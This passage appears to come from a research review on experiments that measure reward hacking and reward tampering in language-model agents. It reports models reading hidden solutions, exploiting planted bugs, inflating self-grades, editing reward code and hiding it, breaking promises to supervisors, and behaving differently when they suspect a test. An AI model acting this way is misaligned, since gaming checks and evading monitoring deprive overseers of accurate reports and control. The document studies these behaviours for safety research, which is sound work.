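An experimenter can avoid much of the uncertainty about detection by building an opportunity to cheat into the task and recording whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and several negotiations. The model had access to a simulated file system alongside each game. Every action passed through software that logged any use of a planted weakness, so no judge had to interpret the model's behaviour afterwards.

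The experiment covered 12 models, each with five runs per environment and three consecutive games per run. The average hack rate, meaning the share of runs with at least one logged hack, was 17.2 percent, and individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. Models exploited planted bugs in the game's code in 34.8 percent of runs, read an opponent's private instructions in 17.5 percent, opened a hidden solution in 12.7 percent and inserted text into the opponent's instructions in 3.8 percent. None of these actions changes how the game awards a win, so they are closer to gaming than to tampering. The same method would measure tampering if the experimenter planted an editable score.

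The log records what a model did but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The Wordle instructions mentioned the file system and did not forbid reading other files. Repeated hacking is better evidence of a deliberate choice. In runs of ten Wordle games with memory, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Even repeated hacks varied in effect, as opening the hidden solution reliably raised the win rate but some of the bugs helped little.

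*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up, applied the method to 89 coding tasks. It placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and logged access to them. With no warning in the prompt, five agents opened these files in 22.7 to 47.7 percent of runs. A note in the folder, as printed in the paper, described the files' purpose but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. This run counts the same in the log as one in which an agent copied the solution without disclosing it.

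### Access, behaviour and payoff

Small changes to the prompt can change these rates substantially. In the Wordle experiments, two models opened the hidden solution in every run when the prompt gave its location, and never when they had to look for it. On the coding tasks, a direct instruction not to read the folder reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5 percent to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 percent after a vague warning and was still 16.3 percent when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

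The choice of benchmark matters just as much. The coding study also ran four of its models on two other benchmarks. On EvilGenie, none of them hacked more than 2 percent of the problems. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, they hacked 78 to 100 percent. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench. A hack rate therefore depends on the opportunities and instructions a model receives as well as on the model itself. The planted rates are also lower bounds on cheating in those tasks, because the log records only the routes that the designers planted.

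None of these rates measures an incentive. Measuring one would require keeping the agent's access fixed while changing what it gains from a higher score. An agent that edits the evaluator equally often when it gains nothing from a higher score may be acting from habit, or may have misunderstood which files it was supposed to change. The closest test in these studies used prompts in the text games that promised rewards for winning or threatened to replace the model if it lost. These prompts had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when the stated stakes were higher. But a model may not believe such a prompt, and winning is also the goal of the game, so the prompts are a weak substitute for studies that vary what the agent gains from tampering.

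## Testing whether language-model agents respond to control over their reward

An experimenter can isolate the effect of control over reward by running the coding agent from the image classifier example with two different rewards. In one group of runs, the reward is the score from the editable scoring program in the agent's workspace. In the other, it is the score from a protected copy of that program. The agent sees the same files and can make the same edits in both groups, but editing the scoring program can raise the reward only in the first.

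Suppose agents edit the scoring program in 40 percent of episodes in the first group and 12 percent in the second. Accidents, misread instructions and habits from earlier training should be about equally common in both groups, so they can explain the 12 percent but not the 28-point difference between the groups.

response to payoff = tampering rate when tampering pays − tampering rate when it does not

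The second group is a better baseline than a no-op agent because it works on the task. RewardHackingAgents came close to this design by locking the evaluator, but its agents did not learn from the score, with or without the lock.

An experimenter can train two copies of a model on different rewards to test what the learning algorithm favours, or change an already trained model's beliefs about its reward to test whether its choices depend on them. The results could differ, since a habit rewarded during training may continue after the reward stops.

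### A model that grades itself

Africa and Ting changed the reward during training. They first derived a condition under which manipulating the measurement is strictly better than doing the task. In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the measurement, not on the true state of the world. Task actions can affect the measurement only by changing the world, while manipulating actions affect it directly. They assume that manipulation is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1, and that task actions yield at most some r_task < 1.

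An agent that manipulates at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the most that any policy can earn. An agent that does the task once and manipulates from then on earns at most r_task + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is at least

1 − r_task

If the best honest summary of an article earns 0.3, for example, each honest summary earns the agent at least 0.7 less than the 1 it would get by manipulating. This gap doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even a myopic agent does better by manipulating. However, the result depends heavily on its assumptions, which leave out failed attempts at manipulation and any limit on the total gain, such as the cap in Metoyer's experiments. The assumptions also fail if the agent can do the task perfectly, because honest work then earns 1 as well.

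In the experiment, a language model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. Africa and Ting compared three arms.

| Arm | Model grades itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score for the answer |
| Honest | Yes | External score for the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so only the effect of the grade on the reward differed. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm that makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary.

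Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.92 on summaries in the Selfgrade arm and 0.55 in the Honest arm. It was about 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade arm, and near zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic in the Honest arm. It can't be calculated for the Control arm, whose models gave no grades. When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade arm, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20 in the Control arm.

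On summaries, the response to payoff is therefore about 0.37. If accuracy in the Honest arm was about 0.20, as in the Control arm, the average grade was roughly 0.75 in the Honest arm and 0.97 in the Selfgrade arm. Higher grades then account for 0.22 of the difference and lower accuracy for the other 0.15. Accuracy may have fallen because the Selfgrade arm didn't reward accurate answers, rather than because the model gave up the task in order to manipulate. An additional arm that rewarded the average of the self-grade and the external score would show whether models neglect the task even when honest work is still rewarded. A model can inflate its grades without neglecting the task, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

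Inflation may have been highest on summaries because they leave far more room for it, which is a simpler explanation than Africa and Ting's suggestion that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. A model that always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of 1 minus its accuracy, so a model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly cannot exceed 0.20. Inflation can go much higher on summaries, because even a good summary may share few words with the reference and so get a low ROUGE score. This mismatch may also explain much of the inflation in the Honest arm, where a model that gives a decent summary 0.75 may simply be using a different scale from ROUGE.

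The comparison is still good evidence of a tampering incentive in the learning rule, because models with the same prompts inflated their grades more when those grades were used as reward. It is weak evidence on whether the models were trying to get reward. As in Turner's objection, REINFORCE would strengthen high grades even if nothing in the model represented them as reward. A follow-up could move a model trained in the Selfgrade arm to the Honest arm and tell it that its grades no longer affect its reward. If it kept giving itself a 1, habit would be a better explanation than an attempt to get reward.

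A more capable model could create the opposite problem. Africa and Ting warn that it might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developer deploys it. The model would then have a reason to inflate grades in both arms, so the difference between the arms would understate its tendency to manipulate.

### From flattery to the reward code

Before this experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) had tested whether training a model on a series of tasks it could game would lead it to tamper with its reward. In the first task, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that set its reward, but did not train it in that setting.

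The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and covered its tracks in seven of those trials. (Turner's follow-up post gives a lower count for an Anthropic experiment of about this size.) A model trained only to be helpful never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, because the first model's rate is about 137 per 100,000 and the second model's true rate is probably below 3 per 100,000.

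This experiment varied what the models had learned before the test but kept the payoff from editing the code the same for both, so it cannot show whether the trained model would have left the code alone if editing it had gained nothing. The training had rewarded the model for altering a file to look successful, so a general habit of altering files could explain the result about as well as a pursuit of reward. The researchers also told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning, which makes the rate a poor guide to ordinary use.

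Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it, and standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. Training in vulnerable environments can also have more severe effects in later models. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments later attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards.

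### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, have since varied the reward that a trained model expects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever process scores its work) rewards. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. They then measure how much more often the copies write in a given style when they believe the grader, rather than users, prefers it.

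The method addresses other explanations for a model adopting the style a grader rewards. The model might misunderstand, assuming that users want whatever the grader rewards. This kind of inference made the measure useless in early trials with a single authority, and giving the grader and users conflicting preferences removed the ambiguity. The model might also imitate behaviour shown in training, so the documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it. The researchers put these claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test.

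*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
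|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the models' response to the reward they believed they would receive grew from 16 to 78 points. They also sided with the grader more on coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to the documents would not produce this pattern.

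Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. On short programming tasks, models trained to please a particular authority showed the largest gaps in that authority's favour. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points, though the gap changed far less for a second cheating model. A model can cheat without seeking reward. It may have learned a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, that involves no reasoning about reward and might persist however the model's beliefs change.

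The method tests for a motive that could lead to tampering if the model had the opportunity. Following a grader's taste in code is not itself tampering, since the grader's verdict reaches the model unaltered. A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one, because models in some test environments rarely recalled the beliefs the documents were meant to instil.

### Observed and hidden reward in text gridworlds

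A model without information about its reward cannot respond to it deliberately, but training can still shape its behaviour. The text version of AI Safety Gridworlds in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* compares the reward a language model observes with a hidden reward that measures the intended behaviour. Tomato Watering is the only task discussed here that involves tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can tamper with its input by using a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Boat Race, described earlier, involves gaming. Absent Supervisor is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without losing reward when the supervisor is absent.

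| Task | Type | GPT-5-mini, no further training: observed / hidden | Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | Tampering | 13.3 / 3.4 | Not trained |
| Absent Supervisor | Gaming | 28.1 / 13.4 | About 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race | Gaming | 9.4 / 12.7 | About 22 / 0 |

Before training, the Qwen2.5 models performed close to the minimum on the trained tasks and had no comparable gap, so optimising the observed reward created the gap. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's hidden reward also rose, so training taught it part of the intended task along with the shortcut. These results do not show how reinforcement learning affects tampering, because the researchers did not train a model on Tomato Watering.

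The gap for GPT-5-mini in Tomato Watering is also hard to interpret. The prompts left out the goal and the rewards, so a model could use the bucket without knowing what the bucket did. Training some models with a working bucket and others with a bucket that has no effect would show how much of the bucket use is a response to reward.

The Absent Supervisor task already varies the payoff, because taking the shortcut reduces reward only when the supervisor is present. The frontier models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, most likely because they had no way of knowing about the punishment. The gap between their observed and hidden reward therefore came from behaviour that did not respond to the payoff. A model can also look safe because it misunderstands the task. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a near-maximum hidden reward by walking into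 the tile that could shut it down, which it mistook for an item to collect.

### How framing changes the rate

Capable agents can also misunderstand what a task permits. CheatBench, a benchmark by Phan and colleagues, covers ten categories of tasks, from mathematical research to board games. It gives agents assignments that imply honest work and plants a clue to a way of cheating. Most of the cheating is reading hidden answers or using forbidden help, though several categories also count attempts to manipulate the score. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

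The clearest evidence on framing comes from a chess task in which the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original prompt, from an earlier evaluation, said that the test measured the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do without help. Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to chess ability with other players, while keeping the engine equally accessible and useful. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30 percent to zero, with 20 games per condition.

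A payoff experiment therefore needs to keep its wording as constant as possible. Telling one group that a high score will decide whether the model is deployed changes both the stakes and how the agent interprets the task. Direct reminders also have large effects, but these vary by model. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's average score on the benchmark from 47.4 to 2.8 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9 to 58.9 percent. When asked to do its own work, Gemini scored 79.6 percent, slightly above its original 74.9 percent. The software around the model, or harness, also matters. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its developer's harness and in 96.6 percent with a general one.

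Phan and colleagues expect cheating rates to depend on file permissions and on how well the grader detects invalid work, but they list both as factors still to investigate. The reward for cheating does differ greatly between their tasks. In a jigsaw task, the checker accepts only a planted wrong number of pieces, so an agent cannot pass by counting honestly. In a drawing contest, every valid entry ranks sixth, so an agent gains nothing by reading the hidden judging criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 still read them in 90 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

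That 90 percent does not show that the agent was indifferent to payoff, because agents respond to the payoff they expect, and this one could not have known at the start that its rank was fixed. The jigsaw task could test this more cleanly if the checker accepted honest counts in half the runs and the agent had enough practice to learn which kind of checker it faced.

### Models that recognise the test

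All these comparisons rely on an agent behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

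A news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, and can solve harder problems without writing down any steps. An experimenter who searches the written reasoning for suspicion may therefore miss it.

The evidence on how suspicion affects cheating is mixed. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they voiced suspicion of an honesty test and 62.3 percent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an agent that finds the planted clue gains both a reason to suspect a test and a chance to cheat. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that planted opportunities for misbehaviour in real codebases, found that recognising a test usually suppressed misbehaviour,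 with notable exceptions.

Directly changing the agent's suspicion that it is being tested gives better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested a single environment. For the related model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

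This makes falling cheating rates hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, so CheatBench's September figures may already be out of date. In peralice's own tests, which planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also exploited real flaws in the grader for a programming task, and peralice's impression was that it took advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

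When agents recognize that they are being tested, their response to payoff can be hidden even if recognition is equally common in both groups. Suppose the coding agents from the first example suspect a test in 80 percent of episodes in each group and never tamper when they do. Their tampering rates fall from 40 and 12 percent to 8 and 2.4 percent, and the difference shrinks from 28 to 5.6 percentage points.

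If agents recognize the test more often in one group than in the other, the result can reverse, which makes unequal recognition worse than equal recognition. A scoring program that visibly controls the agent's reward may itself make agents suspect a test. Suppose agents never tamper when they suspect a test, and otherwise tamper in 40 percent of episodes when it pays and 12 percent when it does not. If they suspect a test in 95 percent of episodes when tampering pays and 20 percent when it does not, the measured rates become 2 and 9.6 percent, so tampering appears more common when it gains nothing. An experimenter could check for this by telling half the agents in each group that they are being tested. If this sharply changes the difference between the groups, the original comparison was probably measuring suspicion as well as the effect of payoff.
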